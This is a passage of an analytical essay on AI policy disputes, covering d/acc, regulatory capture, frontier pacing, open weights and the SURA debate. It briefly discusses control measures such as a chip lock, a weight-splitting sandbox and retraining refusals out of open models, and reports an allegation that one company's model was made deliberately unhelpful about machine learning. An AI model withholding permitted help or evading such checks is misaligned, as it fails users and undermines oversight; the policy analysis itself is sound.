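The pause only breaks even if work on reducing the risk continues at its ordinary pace, but it would be clearly worthwhile if that work doubled in speed. Buterin's exaggeration therefore weakens his argument only a little. His assumption that ordinary work lowers the risk by a tenth each year is more open to challenge. Lifland doubts that researchers, even with AI's help, are within a year or two of knowing how to make a superintelligence safe. If he is right, they may not know what to work on, and ten times as many people could spend two years on approaches that fail.

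The defences would save some lives during the delay. Pneumonia and similar infections kill more than two million people a year, so cleaner indoor air that prevented half of those deaths would save at least four million people over four years. Saving them is worthwhile in itself, but it would offset less than 2 percent of the 240 million.

Of the two kinds of delay that Buterin supports, a soft pause is also more likely to produce a wartime effort, because it would follow a frightening event and have a deadline, both of which would push people to hurry. If AGI simply arrived in eight years instead of four, nobody would notice an emergency, and people would probably be complacent during the extra years. Buterin's case for those four extra years therefore depends on people starting to build defences before anything has frightened them, as d/acc's proponents have asked them to do since 2023.

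## Do these proposals help large AI companies capture regulation?

Someone can accept that slower AI might save lives and still object that the wrong people would profit from the delay. Companies that already sell AI could welcome a rule that slows everybody down if it slows their competitors more. Accelerationists made this objection before d/acc existed, and economists had worked out the theory behind it decades earlier.

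### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million customers one dollar a year and passes the money to ten companies. No customer will travel to Washington over a dollar, but each company gains $10 million and can easily afford a lobbyist. Stigler thought established firms especially want control over who may enter their market. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not let a single new major carrier start since 1938. (Congress took that power away in 1978, so capture can end, which his theory has trouble explaining.)

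Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, added a second group in 1983. Some American states used to ban the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because the bans closed the legal shops for a day. A politician could please both groups while mentioning only the Baptists. The two groups did not have to conspire, or even meet, and the Baptists could be sincere. So proving that the people who warn about a danger are sincere does not refute a charge of capture.

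Andreessen applied this to AI in June 2023, three weeks after Sam Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, he cast people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists. The bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if the government approved a few AI vendors and kept out start-ups and open-source software. He also counted anyone who is paid to warn about AI as a bootlegger. He argued that the bootleggers usually win because they are cynical and the Baptists are naive.

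Andreessen's main evidence was banking. After the 2008 crisis, reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail". He wrote that the big banks turned the resulting law, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, to their own advantage and grew much larger. JPMorgan Chase, the largest of them, had about 80 percent more assets in 2023 than in 2008, but the American economy grew by slightly more than that in dollar terms. The collapse in the number of new banks after 2010 looks like better evidence for him, though Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated that low interest rates and a weak economy would have caused at least three-quarters of that fall without any new rules.

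### What $5 million costs a small company

According to the theory, a fixed cost can be enough for regulatory capture, even without a corrupt official. One example would be a rule that requires every AI company to spend $5 million a year on lawyers, audits and paperwork.

| Rule | Company with $50 million in revenue | Company with $10 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody spends $5 million | 10 percent of revenue | 0.05 percent of revenue |
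| The same, but companies with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt | Nothing | 0.05 percent of revenue |
| Everybody pays 0.05 percent of revenue | $25,000 | $5 million |

As a share of revenue, the first rule costs the small company 200 times as much as the large one. If both companies normally keep a fifth of their revenue as profit, the small one loses half its profit and the large one loses 0.25% of its profit.

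The large company may even profit from the rule. Suppose the small company closes and a fifth of its sales, or $10 million, moves to the large one. If half of that is profit, the large company has recovered the $5 million the rule cost it. If a second small competitor closes and some of its sales also move to the large company, the large company makes money from the rule.

European privacy law provides some evidence that regulation can favor large companies. The General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018, and the economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that within a week websites had cut the number of outside technology companies they used by 15 percent. The market became more concentrated, and Google's share rose. But the number of outside companies recovered by the end of the year, so at least part of the effect was temporary.

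An exemption removes most of the problem. Under the second rule, no company has to spend more than 1 percent of its revenue. But revenue is a poor guide to danger. A start-up that has raised billions from investors and sells almost nothing would be exempt, even if it was training one of the world's most powerful models. Lawmakers who want to prevent capture therefore have to exempt some companies that safety advocates would want to regulate.

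### Testing Buterin's own proposals

Capture depends on fixed costs, on whether anybody can win an exemption, and on how much discretion officials have, because companies can lobby an official who decides case by case. The d/acc proposals do better on some of these factors than on others.

| Proposal | Who bears the fixed cost | Who has discretion | Who might win an exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for users | Business customers, who would need legal advice | Courts | Militaries and other state users |
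| Liability for deployers and developers | Every such company, in legal fees and any compulsory insurance | Courts, and insurers who choose whom to cover | Companies that lobby for a liability shield |
| Liability for owners of hijacked equipment | Hospitals, laboratories and data centres | Courts | Essential services that could not survive a large award |
| A register of AI hardware | Owners of industrial machines | Officials who keep the register | Militaries |
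| The lock that needs weekly signatures | Chipmakers | Whoever defines industrial hardware, and later the three signing bodies | Makers of chips that count as consumer products |

The table leaves out much of the original programme because that part consists of building things with private money, so there is no regulator to capture. Capture would become possible if governments paid for it. Stigler considered subsidies the most obvious favour an industry can ask for, and many companies could describe their existing products as "defensive" because the word is vague.

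Liability gives large companies fairly little chance to influence how officials use their discretion, because courts deal with one injury at a time and a company cannot spend years cultivating a judge it has not yet met. The greater risk is that the legislature limits liability. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped what nuclear plant operators would pay after an accident, because private insurers would not cover the whole risk. Large AI companies could ask for a similar cap. Compulsory insurance also favours established companies, because insurers can look at their records but have to guess about newcomers.

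The lock's fixed costs would burden small chipmakers more than large ones. If it costs $5 million to design, a company that sells 5 million chips spends $1 per chip, while one that sells 5,000 spends $1,000. Nvidia would hardly notice the expense, but Verdon's company Extropic might if lawmakers decided that its unusual hardware was industrial.

But once the lock is in place, no company can get special treatment, because the signatures work on every machine or on none. The lock is the hardest of the proposals in this dispute for one company to use against another. Companies would lobby earlier, while officials were deciding which chips need a lock.

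Buterin may have a financial interest in his own scheme, because one version would publish the signatures on a blockchain and he co-founded one. It would earn him little, since the scheme would need only a few short messages a week for the whole world.

### Does he give cover to other people's rules?

Even if no company could capture Buterin's proposals, they could still help companies capture other regulation. He could play the Baptist by making fear of AI respectable among technologists, and legislators could then pass a licensing law that he never asked for. Better design would answer the objection that companies could capture d/acc, but not the objection that d/acc lends legitimacy to other rules, because legislators would not be using his design.

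Other people tend to leave out Buterin's conditions when they repeat his views. In December 2025 he told Bernie Sanders that a pause button would be better than slowing everything now. Eleven months later, Francis (2026), in *Crypto Bubble Check*, reported only that Buterin backed slowing the data-centre race. A reader in Congress would learn from that headline that the co-founder of Ethereum wants AI to slow down, but not about the three signatures or consumer hardware.

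Buterin may have given more cover with his donations than with his essays. In 2021 the creators of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, sent him an enormous number of their tokens without being asked. He destroyed most of them and gave away much of the rest. One recipient was the Future of Life Institute, which valued its share at about $665 million. The institute, one of the Baptists in Yandle's terms, went on to publish the 2023 pause letter, support SB 1047 and draft a model state law on AI liability.

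That supports the accelerationist claim that his influence goes beyond his own careful proposals, but it does not show that he was a front for large AI companies. The money came from cryptocurrency traders, he gave it more than two years before he proposed d/acc, and the letter it helped make possible asked the largest laboratories to stop. OpenAI and Meta then opposed SB 1047. Andreessen could still call the institute's staff bootleggers because they earn salaries, but that standard would also apply to anyone a venture capital firm pays to oppose AI regulation.

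Buterin has since become more critical of effective altruism, the movement closest to the institute, though the institute keeps the money he donated. In November 2026 the Chinese news portal 网易 published an interview with him, *对话Vitalik* (2026), under a headline about how he began to rethink effective altruism after giving away hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

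Anthropic is the company that accelerationists most often accuse of regulatory capture. In October 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark published an essay on his hopes and fears about AI. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, replied on X that Anthropic was pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups.

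Anthropic had just supported SB 53, a weaker successor to SB 1047 that mainly requires developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, answered a week later that the law spared companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Companies below that threshold still have some reporting duties if they develop the largest models, but the heaviest duties fall on Anthropic and a few of its biggest competitors. A company that wanted to use the law to crush start-ups would have asked for the heaviest duties to fall on start-ups instead.

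Sacks had a better point about the number of laws. If twenty states each pass a harmless law with its own forms and definitions, and each law costs $250,000 a year to follow, a company that operates in all of them would spend $5 million a year. Anthropic replied that it would prefer a single federal standard. Sacks also wanted a single standard, but the two wanted very different things from it.

### Frontier pacing

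The argument returned on a larger scale on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He called on the leading companies to improve their models more slowly, a proposal known as frontier pacing. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) writes in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* that Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed it and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so more cautiously. The White House pushed back, and officials in Beijing called the proposal fearmongering and a "Cold War playbook" disguised as safety.

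Goertzel thinks much of the worry is reasonable and sincere, but also "thoroughly tangled up with crass self-interest" and with elitism. He draws on evolutionary theory and Freud to argue that people who must balance their own interests against everybody else's tell themselves flattering stories about how well they are doing it. This explanation is more believable than a plot, but it is almost impossible to test because it would fit any executive, whatever they said. Goertzel has his own stake, as he heads a company that builds AI on a decentralised network.

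A more precise accusation is that pacing would let AI companies cut spending that only keeps them level with one another. Suppose three companies each spend $20 billion a year trying to overtake the others, and none succeeds. If all three cut their spending to $15 billion, each keeps its customers and saves $5 billion a year. American cigarette companies were once in this position. In 1969 they offered to stop advertising on television and radio if the government would protect them from antitrust law. Congress banned the advertisements instead, and the companies saved money and became more profitable. The ban may still have been good policy, and pacing might be too, even if it made Anthropic richer.

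An agreement to slow down makes commercial sense only if outsiders slow down too. Otherwise Meta or a Chinese laboratory catches up with the companies that held back. Executives who care only about profit would therefore want a law that binds everybody, so the details of the law that executives ask for are the best evidence about their motives.

Amodei supplied many of those details in a second essay on 30 November, which Lifland quotes at length. He wants companies to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or private testers they license, would examine each model. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee. The government could block a model's release, or even its training and internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

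He also proposes a waiting period to prevent AI from improving itself too quickly. For 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to make its future models more capable, and an agency could extend the period substantially.

These proposals differ greatly in how much they would help large AI companies capture regulation. The waiting period mostly hurts the leading company. It applies to models that go well beyond earlier ones, so the leader has to wait while a company three months behind keeps working and closes the gap. A sensible company that wanted regulation for its own profit wouldn't propose a waiting period while in the lead, unless it expected to control the agency that extends it.

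Mandatory testing is easier to capture. It is a fixed cost, and licensed testers who depend on a few large customers may not want to disappoint them. Before 2008, banks that put together mortgage securities paid agencies to rate them, and the ratings were far too high.

The power to block models gives officials the most discretion, and it is close to the power over market entry that Stigler described at the Civil Aeronautics Board. Amodei wants a defined procedure to keep the decisions from being arbitrary or secret. Lifland supports the power but thinks disputed judgement calls are unavoidable, because nobody can yet measure the risks well enough. Officials who have to guess will rely heavily on experts, and most experts on frontier models work for the companies that make them. An accelerationist who fears capture should therefore object much more strongly to Amodei's plan than to Buterin's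 lock, which gives nobody this kind of power.

One way to judge a company's sincerity is to look at what it gives up voluntarily. Amodei committed Anthropic to trying a 14-day waiting period. Lifland estimates that a company following this rule throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. He estimates that holding back one large training run for six weeks, while other research continues, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These sacrifices are real but small, about what one would expect from either a sincere company that is afraid of losing or a cynical one that wants good publicity.

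Employees as well as executives have called for slower progress. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* reports that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the American government to develop a framework for slowing AI down. Employees with shares may also profit from regulatory capture. But one signer was Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, and Meta argues for the opposite, so she was hardly promoting its business plan.

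If pacing is an attempt at capture, it has not yet succeeded. By early December, the heads of several of the richest AI companies had asked for limits, and the administration had not imposed any. Sacks replied that Anthropic and OpenAI should slow down by themselves. That is a good reply to a company that wants limits for its own profit, but it is less helpful to someone who sincerely believes that slowing down alone would hand the lead to a less careful company.

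### The companies on the other side

Accelerationists tend to apply capture theory only to companies that want rules, but Stigler's argument applies equally to companies that oppose them. A company can gain as much from blocking a useful law as from getting a harmful one passed, and the public is just as unlikely to notice.

Meta is the clearest case. Mark Zuckerberg's essay "The Future is for Everyone" argues for delivering superintelligence to everybody, so that people with competing interests keep each other in check. Platformer goes through his policy proposals and finds that they match Meta's business closely. Faster approval for data centres would help it expand. Looser restrictions on training data would help it in lawsuits brought by writers and artists. Legal protection for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, would let it learn from its competitors'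 models. Meta has created four political committees to fight state AI laws and planned to spend $65 million in 2026. (The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.)

Andreessen's firm is in the same position. It helped fund Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes many state AI laws and started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. On the safety side, International Business Times' *AI Safety Advocates Are Spending Tens of Millions* (2026) describes researchers, technology workers and other donors who back candidates from both parties. Raw Story's *'Blockbuster story' links $50 million pro-Trump contributions to death of major safeguard* (2026), which relays an investigation by the news outlet The Lever, connects technology leaders' donations to the end of a regulatory safeguard. Raw Story is a partisan site, and a donation followed by a favourable decision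 does not prove that the donor bought it. The same caution should apply when accelerationists point out that Anthropic favours laws it could easily afford to comply with.

Both kinds of interest were visible in July 2026, when the Trump administration was considering limits on open-weights models, mainly because of Chinese ones. Nvidia organised an open letter defending open-weights models. Masnick (2026), on the technology blog Techdirt, notes that OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, after people had noticed their absence, and that Anthropic did not sign. Nvidia has good reason to want more open models, because it sells chips to people who run them. Anthropic has never released an open model and competes with companies that do.

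Anthropic replied that it had never called for a ban on open weights. It wanted mandatory safety testing for "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed", along with tougher action against chip smuggling and large-scale distillation. Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, argues that this amounts to a ban. Whether it does depends on what the test requires. If the test only checks that a model refuses dangerous requests, an open model can pass as easily as a closed one. But if the safeguards also have to survive retraining, probably no open model could pass, because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. Such a rule would apply to every company but could still remove the open-weight competitors of companies that keep their models closed.

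*America Should Out-Open China*, by the cryptocurrency policy group Coin Center, addresses the laboratories' worry that open weights squeeze their profit margins. It answers that the internet also needed huge investments, yet its core protocols stayed open and the profits moved to infrastructure, services and security. This is reassuring for the economy as a whole but less so for a laboratory whose main product is the model. The comparison also leaves out safety, because internet protocols never raised the concern that a copy might design a virus.

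### "Contra Scott on SURA"

Buterin sided with the open-weights laboratories in this dispute. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that reposts news, reports that he pointed to the backlash Anthropic faced when it criticised competitors for learning from Claude's outputs. Critics, particularly in China, had argued that Anthropic itself trained Claude on the public internet. He also questioned why Anthropic should decide which safety measures are good enough. He said its behaviour suggests a system in which "rules are crafted by the strongest", a complaint Andreessen could also have made.

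He developed the point on 28 November in an essay about the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander had argued against SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), the advice that employees of a frontier AI company should leave at once, and tell the press and governments why, if they think it is recklessly building something that could end the world. Alexander wanted to keep open what he calls Plan C.

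Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, summarises Plan C in four steps:

1. The companies that care most about making AI safe race to get as far ahead of the others as they can.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI safe.
4. They release it at the last moment before the less careful companies catch up.

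Under Plan C, the winning companies would write the rules for superintelligence themselves, so they would not need to capture a regulator. Buterin compares the plan with a blunter position common in American technology circles, that America should simply win. Both plans would have the good people build a dangerous technology first, on the grounds that they are good. Buterin thinks Alexander's version is wiser and better meant, but that "functionally, the two plans amount to basically the exact same thing".

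Buterin's objection draws on a distinction Alexander made in the 2010s between symmetric weapons, such as violence, which work equally well for good and bad people, and asymmetric ones, such as logic, which work better for people who are right. Racing for a decisive lead is symmetric because every laboratory that considers itself responsible can follow Plan C, and if several do, each will see the others as the threat. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) adds practical doubts. The plan works only if engineers can make a powerful AI safe at all, if they can separate its capabilities from its safety, and if the leader stays in control under great pressure. Buterin also noted that the laboratories' plans for sharing the wealth concentrate on their own countries and give everybody else no enforceable claim.

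Alexander replied that he prefers a pause to Plan C. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes him as saying that his first choice is a pause that everyone joins, including governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. If both fail, he rejects asking the better side to surrender. As an analogy, he wrote that he supports efforts to avoid war but would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, strongly disagrees with Alexander but accepts that he still backs a global pause, and thinks the practical differences are smaller than they look.

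The comparison with Ukraine leaves out the danger to the side that races, because an engineer's mistake with Ukraine's weapons would not kill all Ukrainians. Pace prefers the example of a militia that plans to overthrow the Mexican government before the drug cartels can, and promises to restore democracy afterwards. The government would still arrest the militia after stopping the cartels.

The two sides disagree about whether a careful company makes catastrophe less likely by joining the race to superintelligence. Suppose a careless company's superintelligence carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe and a careful company's carries 10 percent. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 20 percent. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, the average risk falls to 15 percent, and Alexander is right. But joining also speeds up the race and leaves everybody less time for safety work.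 If that raises both risks by a third, the average is back at 20 percent, and joining has not reduced the risk. Nobody knows how much joining would really raise the risks, and Buterin has only "medium confidence" in his essay as a whole.

Buterin's views make it hard to see him as a front for large AI companies. He presents quitting them as a reasonable choice for employees who think the work is too dangerous, and he has "sympathy for open-weights labs in China and elsewhere", whose models cut into the big companies' profits. An accelerationist can more fairly call him inconsistent, because he wants superintelligence to arrive later, yet laboratories that publish strong models make it harder for anyone to slow down. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) gives his answer, that public weights reduce the closed laboratories' advantage and give more people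 access to defensive tools. That addresses the concentration of power, but it does not delay superintelligence.

In the last part of the essay, Buterin considers how he would pursue AI safety if he were more convinced that superintelligence is close and more opposed to open weights. According to EconoTimes, his proposals include spreading defensive AI tools so that no organisation has a decisive advantage, and a "transparent sandbox" that physically splits a model's weights between jurisdictions. No company or government would then hold the complete model.

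The sandbox seems technically possible, though slow. If America, Europe and Asia each held a third of a model's layers, the signal would have to travel round the world for every word or part of a word the model produced. Light takes about 200 milliseconds to make that trip through fibre-optic cable, so the model could produce at most five words a second in any one conversation. That is fast enough for studying a dangerous model. Training one this way would be much harder, because the machines have to exchange far more data.

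Like the weekly signatures, the sandbox protects against capture because no single participant can run the model for its own benefit. Both also have the weakness that any participant can switch the model off. The sandbox is so expensive that only the richest laboratories could use it, and it cannot work for a model whose weights are already public. If governments wanted both sandboxes and open models, somebody would have to decide which models to sandbox, and every AI company would want to influence that decision.

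## Where do the accelerationist camps divide?

Buterin, Verdon and Andreessen all object to a world in which a few companies or officials control AI, but they disagree about what else to fear. Other accelerationists, including Ben Goertzel, differ from all three. Goertzel had attacked the motives behind Amodei's pacing proposal. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Shapira's 2026 interview with him for the podcast Doom Debates, he described himself as "more d/acc than e/acc", yet he would still speed AI up if he could.

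| Question | Verdon | Andreessen | Buterin | Goertzel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is superintelligence a special danger? | No, a large gap in AI power is | No, but people will misuse AI | Yes | Yes, unless its builders design it to care about people |
| Disorder or concentrated power? | Concentrated power | Cartels at home, China abroad | Both | Concentrated power, in the hands of heads of state |
| What may the state do? | Nothing for now | Leave companies alone at home and help them win abroad | Impose liability and share a brake with other states | He expects little good from it |
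| Must humans stay in charge? | No | He assumes they will | Yes | No, but their successors should care about them |

### What the four men fear

Verdon told Manifold that he detests comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons, because he considers the weapons purely destructive. He thinks that intelligence creates order, and that the remedy for an AI that attacks computers or bodies is a better AI that protects them. He worries about a company or country whose AI is so far ahead that it can model everyone else's behaviour and control them.

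Andreessen denies that AI has desires, but in his June 2023 essay he accepted that criminals and hostile governments would misuse it. He wanted governments and companies to respond by using AI for defence. Andreessen had therefore endorsed part of d/acc before Buterin proposed it five months later. His other great fear was that China would win the AI race, so he wanted American companies, scientists and officials to work together until Western AI dominated the world.

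That would create the kind of gap that Verdon calls the greatest danger, and he made no exception for friendly countries. His principle is therefore hard to reconcile with Andreessen's goal. Verdon has not drawn that conclusion, and he told Manifold that he is aligned with the Trump administration.

Goertzel agrees with Buterin that a superintelligence could kill everyone. He adds that faulty software connected to military weapons might do so without being very intelligent. He most fears the period between the first human-level AI and superintelligence, when AI systems would still serve their owners' goals. He would rather see many groups in many countries controlling such systems than "Trump, Xi Jinping, and Putin each controlling a big early-stage AGI".

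### The state, and what comes after humans

Verdon wants no AI regulation until people understand the technology better, whereas Buterin would accept liability rules and, in an emergency, the soft pause. Goertzel says a benevolent world government that sets the pace of AI is a pleasant idea for science fiction. Andreessen's view of the state depends on whether it is restraining American companies or helping them. Strom-Olsen (2026), in *The Self-Interested Case for Techno-Optimism*, a podcast hostile to Andreessen's manifesto, points out that his plan to save the world through technology also suits corporate profits. That is a reason to check his arguments carefully, but it doesn't refute them.

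The four are furthest apart on the last question. In his 2023 essay, Buterin hoped that people would first work closely with AI and later connect to it through brain-computer interfaces, so that human decisions would continue to matter. Verdon likes the same route and told Manifold that he would upload his own mind, but he is also content for machines to develop with no tie to humans. He said that people who remain biologically unchanged will gradually become less fit and die out. He wants to ask how human culture can help machines persist, as well as how machines can serve people.

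Andreessen's manifesto describes intelligent machines as extending what humans can do, so he doesn't need to choose between humans and machines. Goertzel has thought since the 1990s that humans might be as far below a superintelligence as amoebas are below humans. He does not expect such a mind to take orders, but he thinks its first builders can make it care about humans and other sentient beings.

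### Decentralisation with little defence

In January 2025 Buterin noted that some builders who call themselves d/acc describe their focus as offence. Goertzel isn't one of them, but his interview with Shapira shows how easily people can leave defence out of d/acc. He explained the term as "decentralized accelerationism", and Shapira had to add that the "d" also stands for "defensive". Goertzel relies mainly on the character of the AI.

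He has a mathematical argument that an AI that starts out compassionate, and has the right design, will probably remain compassionate as it rewrites itself. He has also tried to show that a nasty AI would become kind, but has not succeeded. The character of the first systems therefore matters a great deal, and decentralisation makes it hard for anyone to control. If twenty independent groups each have a 90 percent chance of building a kind AI, the chance that all twenty succeed is only 12 percent.

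Kind superintelligences might restrain the others. Goertzel expects superintelligences to form a "mindplex", a word Yudkowsky coined for him to describe something between a mind and a society. He thinks they would cooperate closely because agents that share ideas can solve more problems than agents that hide them. But he concedes that a mindplex could be malevolent, and he most fears the period before one forms. During that period, people would need protection that works whatever the AIs are like, such as secure software and clean air.

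Shapira asked Goertzel what he would do with a dial that halved the time until every AI breakthrough. Goertzel would turn it, because he expects to finish before the big companies and the Chinese government either way. But if he needs three years and his closest rival needs four, halving both times would shrink his lead from twelve months to six. People installing air filters would also have half as long to finish.

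### Defence as a business

Entrepreneur First, the incubator Matt Clifford co-founded, took the opposite part of d/acc. It recruits people who may not yet have a company or a co-founder, helps them find a co-founder, and invests in the companies they start. In 2024 it opened a programme for defensive technology called def/acc, a name that keeps only "defence" from the four meanings Buterin gave the "d".

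A founder can join def/acc without believing that AI may kill everyone or supporting a pause, which makes it the easiest version of the idea for an accelerationist to accept. But its companies need customers, who may not pay for benefits that go to other people. Suppose an office can buy germ-killing lamps for $10,000. They would prevent illness that costs the office $8,000 and its workers' families and neighbours another $12,000. Society would gain $10,000, but the office would lose $2,000, so it won't buy the lamps. Security software is easier to sell because the customer gets most of the benefit. Venture investment will therefore tend to produce more cyber-defence than clean public air, unless governments or donors fund the clean air.

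Investor funding also does little to spread power. Investors hope one of their companies will grow very large, and a firm that protects half the world's hospitals from hackers would be a tempting target for anyone who wanted to control those hospitals. Buterin would want the firm's product to be open source, but investors might want to keep competitors from copying it.

### Open source, open hardware and AI at home

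The camps agree most about who should be able to own and inspect AI. A company cannot secretly change or withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. If the hardware is open too, its owners can look for hidden controls. When the model runs at home, no provider can read the conversation. In their debate on a16z crypto's podcast, Verdon and Buterin discussed openness and also spent fourteen minutes on whether cryptography could help humans and AI systems trust each other.

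As an example of what he wants to avoid, Verdon told Manifold that Anthropic had made its Fable model deliberately unhelpful about machine learning, which he called poisoning people's source of truth. He would extend America's First Amendment to speech by machines and create a Second Amendment for AI computing power. He had already discussed the second idea with the libertarian magazine Reason in *Guillaume Verdon* (2024). He wants everyone to own a personal AI, though not necessarily a supercomputer, and he wants a smaller gap between private citizens and large institutions.

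Buterin's soft pause conflicts less than one would expect with a right to own computing power, because it would exempt consumer devices. During the pause, home computers would hold most of the AI compute still running, apart from whatever governments had hidden. But the pause would halt start-ups that rent industrial machines, and Verdon runs a hardware start-up.

Goertzel became convinced in the early days of the web that AI should run on computers all over the world with no central owner. He compared it to the domain name system, which turns web addresses into numbers that computers can use. (That system does have a centre. A single American non-profit organisation coordinates its top level, which shows how hard it is to remove the last central point.)

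The investors are less consistent about openness. Andreessen argued in 2023 that governments should let open-source AI spread freely, and his firm has backed Mistral, a French company known for its open-weights models. It has also backed Safe Superintelligence, one of the most secretive AI laboratories. An investor can profit from either approach, so support for openness may weaken if closed companies turn out to be worth more.

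### One fear, two conclusions

Verdon's case against restraint starts with the kind of people power attracts. He told Manifold that he thinks Dario Amodei is a good person, but that somebody worse could take over Amodei's company, and with it the most powerful tool in the world. An organisation with a central point of control fails if the wrong person captures it. A regulator that can stop AI is such a point, and a world body that can stop it everywhere is a bigger one. He would therefore have many AI systems of similar strength monitor one another.

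He thinks recent events support him. In his account, the American government used one of Anthropic's models for warfare against the company's wishes, and other customers then lost access to it. He concludes that the cautious people who built a powerful central AI lost control of it.

Buterin accepts the argument about capture, but he told 80,000 Hours that he doubts a balance between AI systems would last. If it failed, a world without restraint could end up with a central power anyway. He wants better defences, so that frightened people don't need a protector, and a brake that no single government can control.

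If Verdon describes Anthropic's loss of control correctly, it fits Buterin's argument too, because a state took charge of a powerful model even though no global regulator existed. Verdon thinks a brake on AI development is more likely to lead to tyranny than an unrestrained race, and Buterin thinks the reverse.

### Going slower to go faster

In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, the essayist Venkatesh Rao (2026) argues as an accelerationist for slowing AI down, whereas most people who want to slow it down are afraid of it. He writes, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI," adapting a saying popular among soldiers, who mean that a team in a hurry loses more time to mistakes than it saves by rushing.

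Whether racing produces more AI progress than a slower pace depends on how far ahead one looks. Suppose racing advances AI by three units a year, but each year ends with a 10 percent chance of an accident that leads governments to stop AI for good. A slower pace advances it by two units a year, with a 2 percent chance of such an accident. On average, racing produces more progress over five years, about 12 units against 10, but the slower pace produces more over twenty, about 33 units against 26.

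An accelerationist could accept this argument without believing that AI might kill everyone, as long as they believed that accidents frighten governments. Accidents helped produce the caution that Andreessen blames for the decline of nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American utilities ordered no new reactors for almost thirty years, although rising costs had already reduced orders. A commenter on *PauseAI and E/Acc Should Switch Sides*, a half-joking forum post from 2025, similarly thought that e/acc would do better to accept a slowdown now and get more powerful AI later.

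Rao has not joined the AI safety movement. He published the essay on 13 September, the day after Amodei's, and four days later joked that effective altruism had promised to solve AI safety and "Now we have two problems." *Cognitive Mercantilism* (Rao, 2026) compares the panic over AI to the old belief that wealth is a fixed stock that nations can only take from one another. Rao also calls market capitalism the first planetary intelligence, which is close to Verdon's view that capitalism is an AI algorithm.

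Verdon could reply that somebody must choose the pace, and whoever does will have the central power he fears. Whether they would depends on the mechanism for choosing it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes pacing as going faster when people are comfortable with security and resilience, and slower when progress would overwhelm institutions. He complains that nobody knows how to do this in practice. That vagueness probably helps explain why both an accelerationist and people who fear extinction can support pacing.

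### Must accelerationists admit the risks?

Leicht expects governments to try pacing sooner or later. In his April 2026 essay *Failing the Future*, he had already warned accelerationists that refusing all regulation would leave them with no influence when that happened. He called their most extreme position "more luxury belief than policy platform".

Leicht's main evidence was their record in Washington. Even with a friendly administration, they had only reached a stalemate when they tried to block state AI laws without offering a federal law in exchange. Leading the Future, a political committee that Andreessen's firm helped to fund, had tried to copy a cryptocurrency committee that defeated a few candidates and frightened the rest. It chose to attack Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who was responsible for New York's AI safety law, but the attacks raised his profile and brought him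 donations. Writing before the primary, Leicht conceded that Bores might lose, but argued that a campaign meant to frighten politicians fails if people can keep arguing about whether it worked.

He expected the strategy to get worse with time. Abilities found only in the best models usually become widely available after about nine months, so he thought harmful misuse was likely before the 2028 presidential election. Voters would notice the harm more easily than the benefits. Moderate politicians would then need a record they could defend on television, and because accelerationists would not have given them one, somebody else would write the law.

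Leicht therefore advised accelerationists to help pass a real law in 2027, probably with outside oversight of AI companies and help for workers. He also wanted donors to support moderates instead of punishing critics. Finally, he told accelerationists to prepare an answer that a candidate could give when an opponent calls for a pause, though he admitted he did not know what that answer should be.

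Accelerationists reply that admitting the risks invites restriction. Verdon told Manifold that policy moves towards the most common opinions, which is one reason he argues from an extreme. If politicians settle halfway between two camps, a camp that moderates its position shifts the settlement towards its opponents. Leicht's own account partly supports this reply. He describes accelerationists retreating from a total ban on state laws to narrow exemptions, then to a national framework, and then, in a document from OpenAI, to sweeping social reforms. Leicht thinks they retreated because they had nothing to offer, but a maximalist could answer that each concession led to a demand for another.

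Refusing to bargain makes sense if it blocks laws often enough. Suppose a law's strictness can run from 0 to 100 and safety advocates want 80. If accelerationists offer 20, the two sides meet at 50. If they refuse, they either block the law completely, which leaves strictness at 0, or lose and get 80. Refusal then produces looser rules on average if it succeeds more than 37.5 percent of the time. Leicht in effect predicts that its chance of success will fall below that level as AI causes more harm.

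New York's data-centre moratorium and the Senate's draft bill, both since April, support Leicht's forecast, but no federal law had followed by early December. Verdon said his side had won "at least for now", and wondered whether the pendulum was swinging back.

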